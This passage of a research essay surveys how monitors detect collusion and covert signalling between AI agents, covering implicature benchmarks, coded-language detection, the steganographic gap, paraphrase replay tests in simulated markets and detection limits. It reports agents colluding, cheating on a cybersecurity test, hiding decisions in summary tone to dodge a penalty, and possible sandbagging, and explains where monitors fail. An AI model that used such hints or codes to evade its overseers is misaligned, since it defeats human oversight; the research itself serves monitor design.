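Most of the collusion in Colosseum's conversations and in the two OpenAI incidents was open, and neither incident provides a clear example of a hint. Agents did develop codes in the experiments by Dineen and colleagues, where a monitor checked every message. This pattern fits the theory that agents hint to avoid penalties, since agents that expect no overseer to read their messages have no penalty to avoid.

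But open collusion is also the easiest kind to find. One researcher discovered further sites by having an AI agent search for odd names and phrases that the wiki's agents had reused, according to Axios. METR's largest set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the main message board. Neither search would have found two agents hinting to each other during their ordinary work. The incidents show that agents sometimes collude openly, but we can't conclude from them that hinting is rare.

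Monitoring could also change how agents collude. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Expertium argues that if developers keep closing agents' message boards, disguising messages may eventually become easier than finding a new place to write openly. The pressure to disguise messages would be weak if people closed a board only occasionally, but it could be much stronger if automated monitors caught nearly every attempt during training. Expertium concedes that there are reasons not to worry too much about this yet.

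### What instructed collusion can and can't show

Researchers often tell agents to collude so that they know which agents are colluding and can calculate a detection rate. They also learn something about what a model can do, although a clumsy attempt may not be its best. They learn much less about how often it would collude without being told to.

Instructions may also make collusion easier to detect. In Colosseum, the judge's score rose by at least a point for 15 models told to favour the pair, but for only two with ordinary instructions. If the other pairs with ordinary instructions were colluding, a developer who tested a monitor only on instructed agents would greatly overestimate how well it worked. If they were only coordinating, the judge's low scores were correct. Colosseum can't distinguish these cases because it infers collusion from behaviour, not intent.

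The wiki and Hugging Face incidents are better evidence of what agents do without being told to collude, but the circumstances were unusual. Between 30% and 40% of the targets in the cybersecurity test were impossible to break into in the intended way, which gave many agents a reason to cheat. One researcher also told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Once they reached the message board, they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. So the incidents don't show how often agents would collude while doing ordinary work.

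An evaluation could combine the advantages of both approaches by giving agents a motive and an opportunity to collude without telling them to. Researchers could run the same task with and without the motive, and with and without a monitor that penalises collusion. If agents colluded more when they had the motive, the difference would measure spontaneous collusion. If they then communicated less directly when the monitor was present, that would be evidence of deniable signalling. But the agents would have to take the penalty seriously, and those that recognised the test might behave differently from agents in real use.

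## How well do monitors that read text recognise what is only implied?

A monitor can fail to flag a hint for two reasons. It may not understand the hint, as a tourist might overhear a driver hinting at a bribe to a police officer and not realise it. Or it may understand the hint but lack enough evidence to act, as an honest officer might suspect a bribe but still write an ordinary ticket. The monitor raises no alarm in either case, so its detection rate doesn't show which failure occurred. In Denamganaï's market experiment, the monitor that read one seller's messages and reported no collusion could have failed for either reason.

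A monitor can miss a hint, or it can recognise a possible hint but be unsure whether it was intended. These failures need different remedies. A more capable model, or one that knows more about the situation, may recognise hints that an older one missed. But if the words also have a reasonable innocent reading, even a perfect reader will remain unsure. The operator then has to look for other evidence or let the monitor act on less certainty.

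Most evidence on understanding implied meaning comes from conversations and posts written by people. It therefore measures a skill that monitors of AI agents need, but doesn't show how well those monitors work.

### Can models tell what a speaker implied?

ImplicatureX tests language models on the 271 examples that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues showed to human raters. A model reads a conversation and a claim about what one speaker implied, then answers whether the claim is true or false. The examples include 46 uses of "some" that imply "not all", 31 newspaper excerpts, 144 short invented exchanges and 50 excerpts from real telephone conversations.

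The best models matched people on the simpler types. Several got every "some" example right, as people did, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 94% on the newspaper excerpts, compared with 90% for people. On the invented exchanges, people scored 91% and the best model, GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on, scored 81%. The telephone conversations were much harder. People scored 78%, and the best of the largest models, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 60%.

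However, a far smaller model, Qwen 3 4B, also scored 78% on the telephone conversations, which suggests that the scores reflect something besides understanding. The correct answer is always "true", so a model can do well by accepting every interpretation it is given. In effect, the test measures the detection rate but not the false-alarm rate.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues ran a control that shows how much this matters. They removed the conversation and asked the models whether they believed the statement anyway:

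| Reader | Invented exchanges, statement alone | Invented exchanges, with conversation | Telephone, statement alone | Telephone, with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 71% | 92% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 91% | 59% | 58% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 44% | 81% | 20% | 44% |
| People | Not tested | 91% | Not tested | 78% |

Llama's 60% is hard to attribute to understanding, because it scored slightly higher without the conversation. GPT-5.4 clearly used the conversation, which roughly doubled its score on both types, but it still accepted fewer than half of the telephone implicatures.

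The comparison with human raters may count GPT-5.4's caution as a lack of understanding. In one example, a speaker says that the family lives close to a golf course, which implies that they play near home. A reader who thinks this likely but not certain might reasonably answer "false". The human raters could instead express partial belief on a seven-point scale, and their answer counted as correct if they rated the statement higher than they usually rated statements.

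Monitors also need to revise their interpretation as a conversation continues. When a speaker in the telephone conversations took back an implied belief, confidence in that belief fell in 92% of cases for people, 84% for Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, and only 36% for GPT-5.4 with reasoning. When a further remark supported the belief instead, GPT-5.4 became more confident in 32% of cases.

The researchers estimated GPT-5.4's confidence from ten answers to each question, which probably lowered its scores. If the model had already answered "false" all ten times, the estimate couldn't fall any further. Even an explicit denial of the implied belief lowered the estimate in only half of the cases.

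GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was the newest model in the test. OpenAI has since replaced it with GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6. The other models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families.

### Reading too much into a remark

To be useful, a monitor must detect hints without treating everything as a hint. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests whether models choose the right implied meaning when several are plausible. It keeps a question the same and changes the situation. For example, if a father sternly asks his daughter whether she has done her homework while she is playing a game, he is telling her to do it. If a panicked student asks her classmates the same question, she is implying that she hasn't done hers.

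GPT-4o generated the situations, and Arai and Ren kept 819 cases in which at least four of five people agreed on the meaning. They tested 12 models on 400 of the harder cases, each with five possible answers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, while people averaged 88%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65%, GPT-5 scored 62%, and most of the others were close to 60%. Newer models have since replaced all the leading models in the test.

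Arai and Ren chose the hard cases partly because models had disagreed with people about them, so the gap is probably wider than in typical conversations. GPT-4o scored 82% on the full set.

Models often chose a harsher meaning than people did. For example, an older sibling confidently offers to carry shopping for a younger one who is struggling. People saw an offer of help, but a model took the remark to mean that the younger sibling clearly couldn't cope. In another case, a parent who had earlier ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks the child to turn the volume down. People took this as a simple request, while a model read it as an apology.

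In each case, the model relied too heavily on one detail, such as "confidently" or "sheepish". A monitor with this tendency could raise false alarms about ordinary messages, especially if it is told to look for misconduct.

Arai and Ren also compared situations written by people with those written by GPT-4o. People tended to leave more unsaid about tone, relationships and earlier events, while GPT-4o included more explicit cues. If developers use a model to write hints for testing a monitor, those hints may therefore be more obvious than real ones, and the test would overstate the monitor's detection rate. GPT-5.4 scored 81% on the invented exchanges in ImplicatureX but 44% on the telephone conversations, which is consistent with this concern.

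### Noticing an evasion without grasping what it concedes

Most conversations in these tests are friendly, but a monitor may have to read messages from agents that want to mislead it. That is closer to a lawyer questioning a hostile witness. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) uses cross-examinations from the American criminal trials of the West Memphis Three, O.J. Simpson and two executives of the energy company Enron.

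Three people trained in linguistics or journalism judged whether each answer in about 800 exchanges was relevant, clear and believable, and whether it helped or harmed the witness's side. Zheng and colleagues then gave 12 models the same instructions and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Judgement | Agreement among people | Average agreement between models and people |
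|---|---|---|
| Is the answer relevant? | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Is it clear? | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Is it believable? | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Does it help or harm the witness's side? | 0.59 | 0.14 |

The models' high scores for relevance and believability are weak evidence of skill, because most answers had no such problem and a model could agree with people by rarely reporting one. The low score in the last row shows a serious weakness, as the models were much worse at judging what an answer gave away than how the witness answered.

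A prosecutor asked Richard Ofshe, a defence witness on police coercion, how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. He replied that in one case a court had rejected a line of testimony that his own would have supported. The answer was damaging, although he tried to limit the harm. One model recognised the damage, but after going back and forth in its written reasoning, it decided that the answer had helped him. It mistook his attempt to limit the damage for a benefit.

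A monitor with the same weakness might detect that Samuel Bronston answered a question about himself with a fact about his company, but not why that mattered. It would then detect that an agent was being evasive without being able to tell whether the evasion was important.

Larger models agreed somewhat more with people about whether an answer helped or harmed; kappa was 0.10 higher on average. Reasoning generally didn't help, and it made models worse at estimating how much an answer had hurt the witness, though o3-mini was an exception. The models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, all now several generations old. The results for reasoning may not apply to newer models, which developers have trained much more extensively to reason.

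### Does it help to explain the theory?

Developers can give a monitor a short account of how people imply things. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) tested this approach on 520 multiple-choice questions about indirect requests, irony, metaphor, polite lies and remarks that break Grice's maxims. Each prompt summarised either Grice's theory or relevance theory, which holds that listeners look for an interpretation that tells them a lot for little mental effort. The prompt then told the model to reason in line with that theory before answering.

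The summary of Grice improved every model tested, with gains over the better of two ordinary prompts ranging from 3.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 9.6 for Microsoft's phi-4. GPT-4o overtook the human average. Scores on irony improved most. Naming a theory without explaining it added about 1 to 3 points in the larger models, which suggests that their training had already covered the theory but they didn't always apply it.

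More capable models may gain less from help with interpretation. Arai and Ren wrote prompts that either discouraged strong or hostile interpretations or led the model through the question, the context and the speaker's intention. Across the full set of cases, the best prompt raised GPT-5-nano's score from 41% to 73% and GPT-5-mini's from 71% to 81%, but the prompts made little or no difference to larger models. In the courtroom study, general guidance and worked examples also changed the results only slightly.

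Adding a summary of Grice's theory to a monitor's instructions costs little, particularly if the operator uses a small model. But these tests are multiple choice, and every question has a best answer. A summary that helps a model choose that answer could also lead it to find hints in messages that contain none, and Sato and colleagues didn't test for that.

### How well do models detect coded language?

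Content moderators have a related problem, because some users disguise what they write to get past moderation. For *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, and two trained annotators found that 44.8% contained coded language. The researchers then tested how well three models detected it, with and without a taxonomy in the prompt that described 11 ways of disguising meaning.

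Besides the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, researchers in this field report precision, the share of flagged cases that really are guilty. The approximate rates below follow from the accuracy and average recall that Firoozfar and colleagues published:

| Model | Detection rate, without and with taxonomy | False-alarm rate, without and with taxonomy | Precision, without and with taxonomy |
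|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60%, 77% | 7%, 10% | 88%, 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72%, 80% | 9%, 14% | 86%, 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67%, 73% | 10%, 9% | 85%, 86% |

The taxonomy helped GPT-5.4 most. With it, the model found about 17 more of every 100 coded posts but wrongly flagged about three more of every 100 innocent ones. The trade-off was clearer in pinpointing the coded expressions, where the taxonomy raised the share GPT-5.4 found from 48% to 62% but lowered its precision from 79% to 71%.

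A taxonomy can also make detection worse. Firoozfar and colleagues tested four older taxonomies, and GPT-5.4 was slightly less accurate with two of them than with no taxonomy. They attribute the difference to how much each taxonomy covers. A model given an incomplete list may look only for what is on it.

Most of the 11 categories involve changing the form of words, such as their spelling, so they are closer to codes than to hints. One category resembles implicature, because readers have to infer the meaning from a description and the context. GPT-5.4 flagged 65% of the 135 posts in this category without the taxonomy and 76% with it. Its detection rate rose more for posts that used formal encoding systems, from 59% to 95%. A model can look for a fixed rule once it has been described, but it still has to work out an implied meaning each time.

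The taxonomy also improved accuracy on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, about half of them coded. GPT-5.4 rose from 58% to 70%, Sonnet from 72% to 81%, and DeepSeek from 55% to 63%. Without the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek did little better than guessing, though they had done fairly well on English posts. All three models now have newer versions.

The Chinese reviews came from a dataset by Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, whose title refers to a pun that customers used to criticise food. Wan and colleagues tested five older models on the dataset:

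| Model | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 80% |

These precision figures would be much lower in everyday use, because coded reviews would be rarer. In the dataset, 900 of the 7,744 reviews were coded, or about 12%, but among ordinary restaurant reviews only 19 of 5,391 were, or 0.35%. Gemini's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of innocent reviews. At that rate, it would find 17 or 18 of the 19 coded restaurant reviews and wrongly flag about 320 others, for a precision of about 5%. The true figure might be somewhat higher, since the dataset includes many innocent reviews that the researchers chose because they resembled coded ones.

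### Learning what a group's words mean

Much of the slang on extremist forums, like a private hint, depends on background that outsiders lack. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) studied the white supremacist forum Stormfront and a forum for incels, a misogynistic community of men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. For each forum, an expert judged whether each of 3,050 words was part of the group's own language. Seven models, all now old, then attempted the same task.

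The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had an F1 score of 80.0% for the incel forum and 64.4% for Stormfront. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one number that is high only if both are. The Stormfront result is arguably more impressive, because a program that flagged every word would have scored only 23% there, compared with 63% on the incel forum. Those scores differ because in-group terms made up about 13% of the Stormfront words and nearly half of the incel words.

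De Kock and colleagues found that F1 rose by about 10 points when the instructions named the extremist forum and its ideology and gave examples, instead of only defining in-group language. When they added posts containing the word being judged, most models detected more in-group terms but also flagged more innocent words. Any word in those posts may have looked suspicious because of the forum they came from. A monitor that has been told it is reading messages from suspected colluders could develop the same bias.

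Example posts helped much more with working out what a term meant. Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of the incel terms when given only a definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when given full instructions and ten posts. It reached only 73.5% on Stormfront's terms, and most of the improvement came from the first post.

De Kock and colleagues suggest that Stormfront's language relies more on acronyms and symbols, which context often can't explain. Ten posts may show a reader that an acronym is a friendly sign-off, but not what the letters stand for. Examples can also mislead, as with one term that referred to a transphobic meme but happened to be used literally in all ten posts.

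Training on a group's language is another way to supply background knowledge. De Kock and colleagues trained a smaller classifier on millions of forum posts before teaching it to detect radical content. Its scores on two tasks rose by up to about five points, and they sometimes rose even when the posts came from a group with a different ideology.

In a few cases, Llama refused to define a term because it was hateful, mostly when the prompt didn't explain the purpose of the research. A refusal could look like a failure to understand, so developers should check for refusals before concluding that a monitor can't interpret something.

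### Understanding a hint without acting on it

In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), by Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, AI monitors penalised proposals to collude less heavily when they were vague than when they were open. The monitors may have failed to recognise the vague proposals, or they may have lacked enough evidence to act.

Developers could distinguish between these explanations by asking a monitor what the speaker of each message might be implying and whether the evidence justifies an alarm. If the monitor describes a hint correctly but raises no alarm, making it better at recognising hints wouldn't solve the problem. If it never mentions the hint, the operator can try a more capable model or supply more background.

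Asking a monitor what a speaker might be implying could prompt it to report a hint that isn't there. Developers would therefore need to ask the same question about innocent messages and count how often the monitor reports a hint. They would also need to let the monitor give several interpretations with a probability for each, because a forced choice between "true" and "false", as in ImplicatureX, can't distinguish a monitor that missed a hint from one that assigned it a 40% probability.

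The benchmarks make one part of the task easier than it would be in practice. ImplicatureX supplies the implied meaning, and DRInQ supplies five possible meanings to choose from. A monitor reading an agent's messages has to notice that something might be implied and then work out what it is. Even a perfect score on either test wouldn't show how well a model does this.

### What more context can and can't add

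Context helps a monitor most when it supplies the information missing from the inference. A father's question about homework is ambiguous until the reader knows that his daughter is playing a game. Giving Llama ten posts more than doubled the share of incel terms it could define. Similarly, a monitor that knows what each agent is working on and what that agent stands to gain is more likely to see why an odd remark is relevant.

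But a model that has the context may still use it badly. The courtroom models were told which side each witness was on and still misjudged whether answers helped or harmed that side. In DRInQ, models were misled by details that people sensibly ignored, and a longer transcript contains more such details. Conversation length explained little of why some ImplicatureX examples were hard. Llama 3.3 70B gave implied beliefs slightly more credence when the context in a telephone excerpt was longer, or when a remark containing "some" was longer, but length made no clear difference for the newspaper excerpts or the invented exchanges.

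More context also can't rule out a reasonable innocent reading unless it includes something that an innocent speaker would be unlikely to have said or done.

When a hint relies on private background, an operator can sometimes supply that background to the monitor by giving it the agents' instructions and stored memories. This won't work for background that nobody wrote down, such as habits that two copies of a model share because of their training. A monitor built on the same model might share those habits, but it would still have to recognise that the agents were relying on them.

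## Can a monitor detect a hint by watching what the listener does?

A monitor that finds nothing wrong with a message can still look at its effect on the listener, because a secret message is useless unless it changes what somebody does. Prisoners who plan an escape by letter eventually have to try to escape, and a corrupt officer who accepts a driver's hinted bribe has to let the driver go.

Honest messages change behaviour too. If one agent warns another that a file is corrupt, the second agent will stop using the file. To tell a secret from ordinary information, Anwar and colleagues compare how much a message helps the listener with how much it helps an outsider. If it helps the listener much more, it contains something only the listener can use.

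### How to calculate the steganographic gap

The overseer first chooses a question with a right answer, Y, such as which supplier will win a contract. An agent sees some background, X, and answers in some way, d. A scoring rule, u, gives it 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its best possible average score from the background alone is:

U(Y | X) = max E[u(Y, d(X))]

Here E is the average over many cases, and the maximum covers every way of answering that is within the agent's abilities. If the agent also sees the message, Z, its best average score is U(Y | X, Z). The usable information in the message is the improvement:

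I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

The usable information in a message depends on the listener as well as the content. A message in French may state the answer outright, but it has no usable information for an agent that can't read French.

The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the outsider's. Dividing the gap by the receiver's usable information gives a normalised version, with a maximum of 1:

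Gap = I(receiver) − I(outsider)

Normalised gap = 1 − I(outsider)/I(receiver)

Suppose both agents answer correctly half the time without the message:

| Agent | Accuracy without the message | Accuracy with the message | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Outsider | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

The gap is 35 points, and the normalised gap is 1 − 5/40, or 0.875, which means the outsider can't use seven-eighths of the help the receiver gets from the message.

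Measuring improvement accounts for an outsider that is worse at the task. If the outsider started at 40% and reached 80%, it would still be ten points behind the receiver, but the message would have helped both equally, so the gap in improvement would be zero.

The steganographic gap depends on how useful a secret is rather than how long it is, so one decisive bit can produce a large gap. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) explains why limiting the amount of information that leaks doesn't limit the harm. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program that handles confidential data from leaking it, for example through the exact amount on a bill. He suggested limiting how much information could get out. But agents that understand the data can use whatever capacity remains to send the most damaging fact, such as whether a person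 is likely to default on a loan, which takes only one bit.

The gap can also be large when a monitor cannot detect anything hidden by reading the messages. Suppose the question is whether a message contains anything hidden, and the code is perfectly secure. A receiver that knows the code can always tell, while an outsider can only guess, so the normalised gap is 1.

To use the method, an overseer must be able to copy the message, show it to both agents, and observe their responses somewhere safe, such as a simulated environment. The message must also affect those responses before the test ends. An hour-long test will miss an instruction to do something next month. Schroeder de Witt similarly warns that watching for the effects of secret messages helps only if those effects appear in time to prevent harm.

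### Testing the gap on hidden reasoning

Anwar and colleagues mostly tested the gap with one model as both sender and receiver. The model wrote out reasoning and later used it to answer a question. In the simplest experiment, they scrambled a growing share of the words before showing the reasoning to the outsider. When the outsider was a copy of the receiver, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words scrambled to 1 with all of them scrambled. When the outsider was a smaller model, the gap was sometimes negative, because the smaller model was worse at the questions to begin with and gained more from readable reasoning than the receiver did.

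They also trained three versions of a small model to track a series of coin flips. One reasoned in plain words, one used two code words, and one used four. When the version with four code words was the receiver, the normalised gap was 0.92 if the outsider had been given none of them and 0.29 if it had been given two. When the version with two was the receiver and the outsider had been given neither, the gap was 0.70. The outsider lacked two code words both when the gap was 0.29 and when it was 0.70, so the number of code words an outsider lacks is a poor guide to how much it will miss.

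When the outsider had more time to reason, the gap shrank and the outsider more often worked out what the code words meant. In another experiment, the receiver was a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write in a cipher. The gap grew as the receiver was trained further, but it was smaller when the outsider was also based on GPT-4.1 than when it was based on GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help them read each other's ciphers, although GPT-5's stricter safeguards might also explain the difference.

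The size of the gap depends heavily on which question the overseer asks. In one experiment, scrambling the words left the numbers readable, so the outsider could still find the answers to maths problems and the gap was close to zero. When the question was whether the same text mentioned being in a test, the gap rose sharply as more words were scrambled. An overseer who asked only about the maths would have concluded that nothing was hidden.

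### A signal that anyone could read

One experiment comes close to a public hint. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on each loan from its own summary. In the training data, the applicant's nationality determined the right decision, while a sensible rule based on income and expenses was right only 70% of the time. The model lost reward if it mentioned nationality, and it learned to convey the decision through the summary's tone instead.

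The outsider was the same model before this training. With the summary, both agents got 88% of the decisions right. The receiver gained 11 points from it and the outsider about twice as much, so the gap was negative. Anwar and colleagues conclude that this was not steganography by their definition, since any capable model could read the signal.

In further experiments, they planted six codes in loan summaries and trained a receiver to read each one perfectly. The outsider, which had learned to judge loans from 1,500 ordinary summaries, was 48% to 74% accurate on the coded ones, 27 to 52 points below the receiver. Four of the codes depended on the summary's format or wording, and two depended on what it said about the applicant. The gaps for those two were 28 and 48 points, and they were still 30 and 42 points after a thorough paraphrase. The method can therefore detect a private signal that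 survives paraphrasing.

Some of the 52-point gap was an artefact of writing style. The outsider had learned from short, simple summaries, but the coded ones were longer and more analytical. When Anwar and colleagues asked the outsider to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would reduce the gap to about 35 points.

One of the two codes based on meaning was a favourable or unfavourable slant on the facts. This seems similar to the tone that any model could read in the earlier experiment, but the outsider scored only 72% this time, probably because it was a different outsider. The earlier one had no training on the task and could go along with the tone. The new one had learned to decide from ordinary summaries, in which slant was unrelated to nationality. So whether a signal counts as public can depend on which outsider the overseer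 picks.

### When the gap is misleading

A gap can appear even when nobody has hidden anything. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a noisy measurement from which a capable agent can guess the answer correctly 69% of the time. An outsider that can't use the measurement is right only 50% of the time, so the gap is 19 points. They recommend comparing several outsiders of different abilities. If the gap persists even with very capable ones, a hidden signal becomes more likely.

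There may also be no gap even when something is hidden. A receiver that suspects a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Ignoring every message would look odd, so the receiver has to do about as well as the outsider. The overseer can make this harder by using several outsiders or keeping their identity secret.

The overseer's test may leave out a fact that the message depends on. Suppose a hidden message tells the receiver to do the opposite of whatever its manager recommends. If the test doesn't include the recommendation, the message doesn't help even the receiver predict the right action. Once the overseer adds the recommendation, the receiver can use the message but the outsider can't. Anwar and colleagues prove that such cases are always possible, so a test should resemble real use as closely as it can.

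They also prove that no finite list of questions is enough. For any list, some message would show no gap on the listed questions but would show one on a question outside the list. But such a message has to be useless for everything on the list, and each new question can only reduce the number of messages that go undetected. A company that worries mainly about price-fixing and leaked passwords could learn a good deal from questions about those, though it might miss other secrets.

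### Replaying a message in different words

Denamganaï avoids the need to choose a question by looking at what the listener does in its own task. If two agents share a code in the wording of their messages, a paraphrase should change the partner's behaviour but make no difference to an outsider. The overseer can test this afterwards from the agents' logs:

1. Choose a turn at which the partner had just received a message from the speaker, and retrieve the prompt that the partner saw.
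2. Write a paraphrase that keeps the meaning of the message.
3. Give the original prompt to the partner's model five times, and then five times more. Give it the version with the paraphrase five times.
4. Do the same with the outsider, a fresh copy of the model without the partner's private instructions and notes.
5. Sort the replies by what the listener does. In Denamganaï's market, a seller can lower, hold or raise its price, or withdraw its offer.
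6. For each listener, measure how much the paraphrase changed the mix of replies. Then subtract the difference between the two sets of replies to the original message.
7. Subtract the outsider's result from the partner's, and average over many turns.

Denamganaï measures the change in the mix of replies by adding up the differences in each action's share and halving the total. Suppose the partner holds its price in all five replies to the original message, but holds in one and lowers in four after the paraphrase. The share of "hold" falls by 0.8 and the share of "lower" rises by 0.8, so the change is half of 1.6, or 0.8.

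Some of that change may be chance, because a model often gives different replies to the same prompt. If the second set of replies to the original message contains four "hold" replies and one "lower", chance has produced a difference of 0.2. Subtracting this from the change after the paraphrase leaves 0.6. If the outsider also changes by 0.2 after the paraphrase and by 0.2 without it, its result is zero, and the final score for this turn is 0.6. Without the subtraction, a partner whose replies merely varied more than the outsider's could look like a colluder.

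### Five kinds of market

Denamganaï ran the test in simulated markets where three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, traded for ten hours. Each lot was worth 80 to the sellers and 100 to the buyers, so sellers gained by keeping prices high. Every seller could send the other sellers one message an hour. A script wrote the speaker's messages so that the code would be unrelated to their meaning.

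There were ten markets of each kind, and Denamganaï replayed 40 hours from each. In the fifth kind, the speaker used the code and also openly stated an intention, which sometimes contradicted the code. The table gives these hours separately. Its last column shows how often a monitor that read every seller's messages reported collusion:

| Kind of market | Replay score | 95% interval | Markets the monitor flagged |
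|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention, in agreement | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 | 9 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention, in conflict | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 | 9 of 10 (the same markets) |

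The replay scores separate the markets with a code from those without one. In an earlier run, the partner's result was 0.62 and the outsider's was 0.00, so the whole difference came from the partner. The test worked even though the partner didn't always follow the code. When the speaker also stated an intention, the partner followed the code in only 59 of 90 hours.

A score of zero could mean that the outsider ignored the speaker. To check this, Denamganaï compared the outsider's reactions to different messages in the markets where the speaker openly stated an intention. The outsider responded to what the speaker said, but only slightly.

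The monitor's flags were worthless as evidence of collusion, because it flagged 88% of the markets with collusion (35 of 40) and 90% of the markets without it. It also never named the two colluding sellers. The other monitor, which read only the speaker's messages, could not detect the code, because the script produced the same mix of messages with and without it. It also missed the stated intentions, because a single seller that says it will keep its price doesn't appear to be coordinating with anyone.

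The false-alarm rate may somewhat overstate the monitor's mistakes. In the markets labelled as innocent, sellers talked openly about minimum prices without being told to collude, and a competition regulator might well object to that. Both monitors also used the same small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and a stronger one might have identified the pair.

The replay test had an easy code to detect. Denamganaï chose a code that paraphrasing would destroy, told the partner what it was, and used agents that didn't expect a test. The test replaced only the latest message with a paraphrase, so it could miss a code that depended on earlier messages. The results show that the method can work, but not how well it would detect a code that agents had developed for themselves.

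### Why the replay test can't detect a hint

Denamganaï proves that if both listeners respond only to the meaning of a message and the paraphrase is perfect, the test gives a score of zero regardless of what the pair is planning. The paraphrase preserves the meaning, so neither listener has a reason to change its behaviour.

This rules out both public and private hints. Suppose two colleagues remember a disastrous project in Leeds, and one tells the other that a new proposal reminds her of Leeds. He understands that she wants to reject it, though a stranger wouldn't. Any faithful paraphrase would still mention Leeds, so her colleague would react to it in the same way.

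Anthropic has used another test with this weakness. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic looked for encoded reasoning in Claude Opus 4.6 by training one copy of an earlier version on the model's reasoning and another copy on paraphrases of that reasoning. If the first copy had done better, the original wording might have contained something useful that the paraphrases lost. But paraphrasing preserves a code that depends on meaning, so both copies can learn it and will do equally well.

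To detect a signal carried by a message's meaning, the overseer has to change that meaning. *Beyond the Transcript* describes a monitor that does something similar with agents that exchange internal states instead of text. It compares how a receiver behaves after the suspect message with how it behaves when the message is blocked or replaced with a neutral one. In the simulated auction, this comparison alone had an average AUROC of 0.81 when all the agents ran on the same model. The monitor reached 0.99 only after its designers added checks for unusual internal states. The receiver had been told to expect a private message and work out its intent, which probably made it respond more strongly.

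An overseer would learn whether the listener acts on a written message by blocking it, but listeners act on honest messages too. The overseer would still need to know whether an outsider would have reacted the same way.

### Watching a whole group from outside

Replaying a message requires access to the listener's model and prompts. When agents from several companies meet in a marketplace, no single overseer is likely to have that access. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector that uses only what is visible from outside: the agents' messages, their tool use, and the timing of both. In one intended setting, suppliers' agents bid for contracts and some of them secretly agree on who will win each round.

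The detector combines five kinds of evidence:

- whether an agent's messages help to predict outcomes, such as who wins, over many runs
- whether it matters which agent did what, which the detector tests by shuffling the agents' names
- whether the wording differs from what is normal in that setting
- whether the timing of messages and actions forms a pattern
- whether the agents use their tools in unusual sequences or with unusual inputs

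A program turns these into a single score. The operator sets the threshold by running the detector on episodes known to be innocent and picking a score that only, say, 1% of them exceed. The false-alarm rate in real use will then be about 1%, provided that innocent episodes there resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

The first two kinds of evidence could in principle pick up hints, because they don't depend on unusual wording. However, honest messages also predict outcomes. For example, a supplier who mentions a stock shortage will probably bid high and lose. Agents with different jobs also aren't interchangeable, so shuffling their names could make an honest group look suspicious. Ghanem regards signals sent by choosing which true thing to say as the hardest case, since they leave few traces in wording, timing or tool use.

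How well the detector works is unknown, because Ghanem's result tables contain only placeholder numbers. But Ghanem does prove a limit, similar to Cachin's, on any detector that works from the same records:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(D/2)

D is again the relative entropy, this time between the records of innocent and colluding groups, measured in nats. If D is 0.005, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% can catch at most 6% of colluding groups. If the detector has access to only a quarter of the colluders' messages, and each message contributes separately to D, the limit falls to 3.5%.

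This limit applies to a monitor that only observes. A replay provides evidence, absent from the records, of what the listener would have done if the message had been different. Ghanem suggests that a monitor that intervenes in the agents' communication might also do better, but leaves this for future work. Colosseum's regret measure doesn't require such intervention, but it shows only who gained, not which message, if any, was responsible.

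### What the two tests reveal about hints

In the worked example, the receiver improved from 50% to 90% and the outsider reached only 55%. Suppose instead that the message is a public hint, which the outsider works out almost as well as the receiver, reaching 88%. The outsider gains 38 points and the receiver 40, so the gap falls to 2 points and the normalised gap to 0.05. A more capable outsider would narrow the gap further.

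Like the honest officer, the overseer then understands the hint but can't prove it. Kaushik and colleagues found that as messages between agents became less direct, detection by monitors could fall faster than the partner's ability to coordinate.

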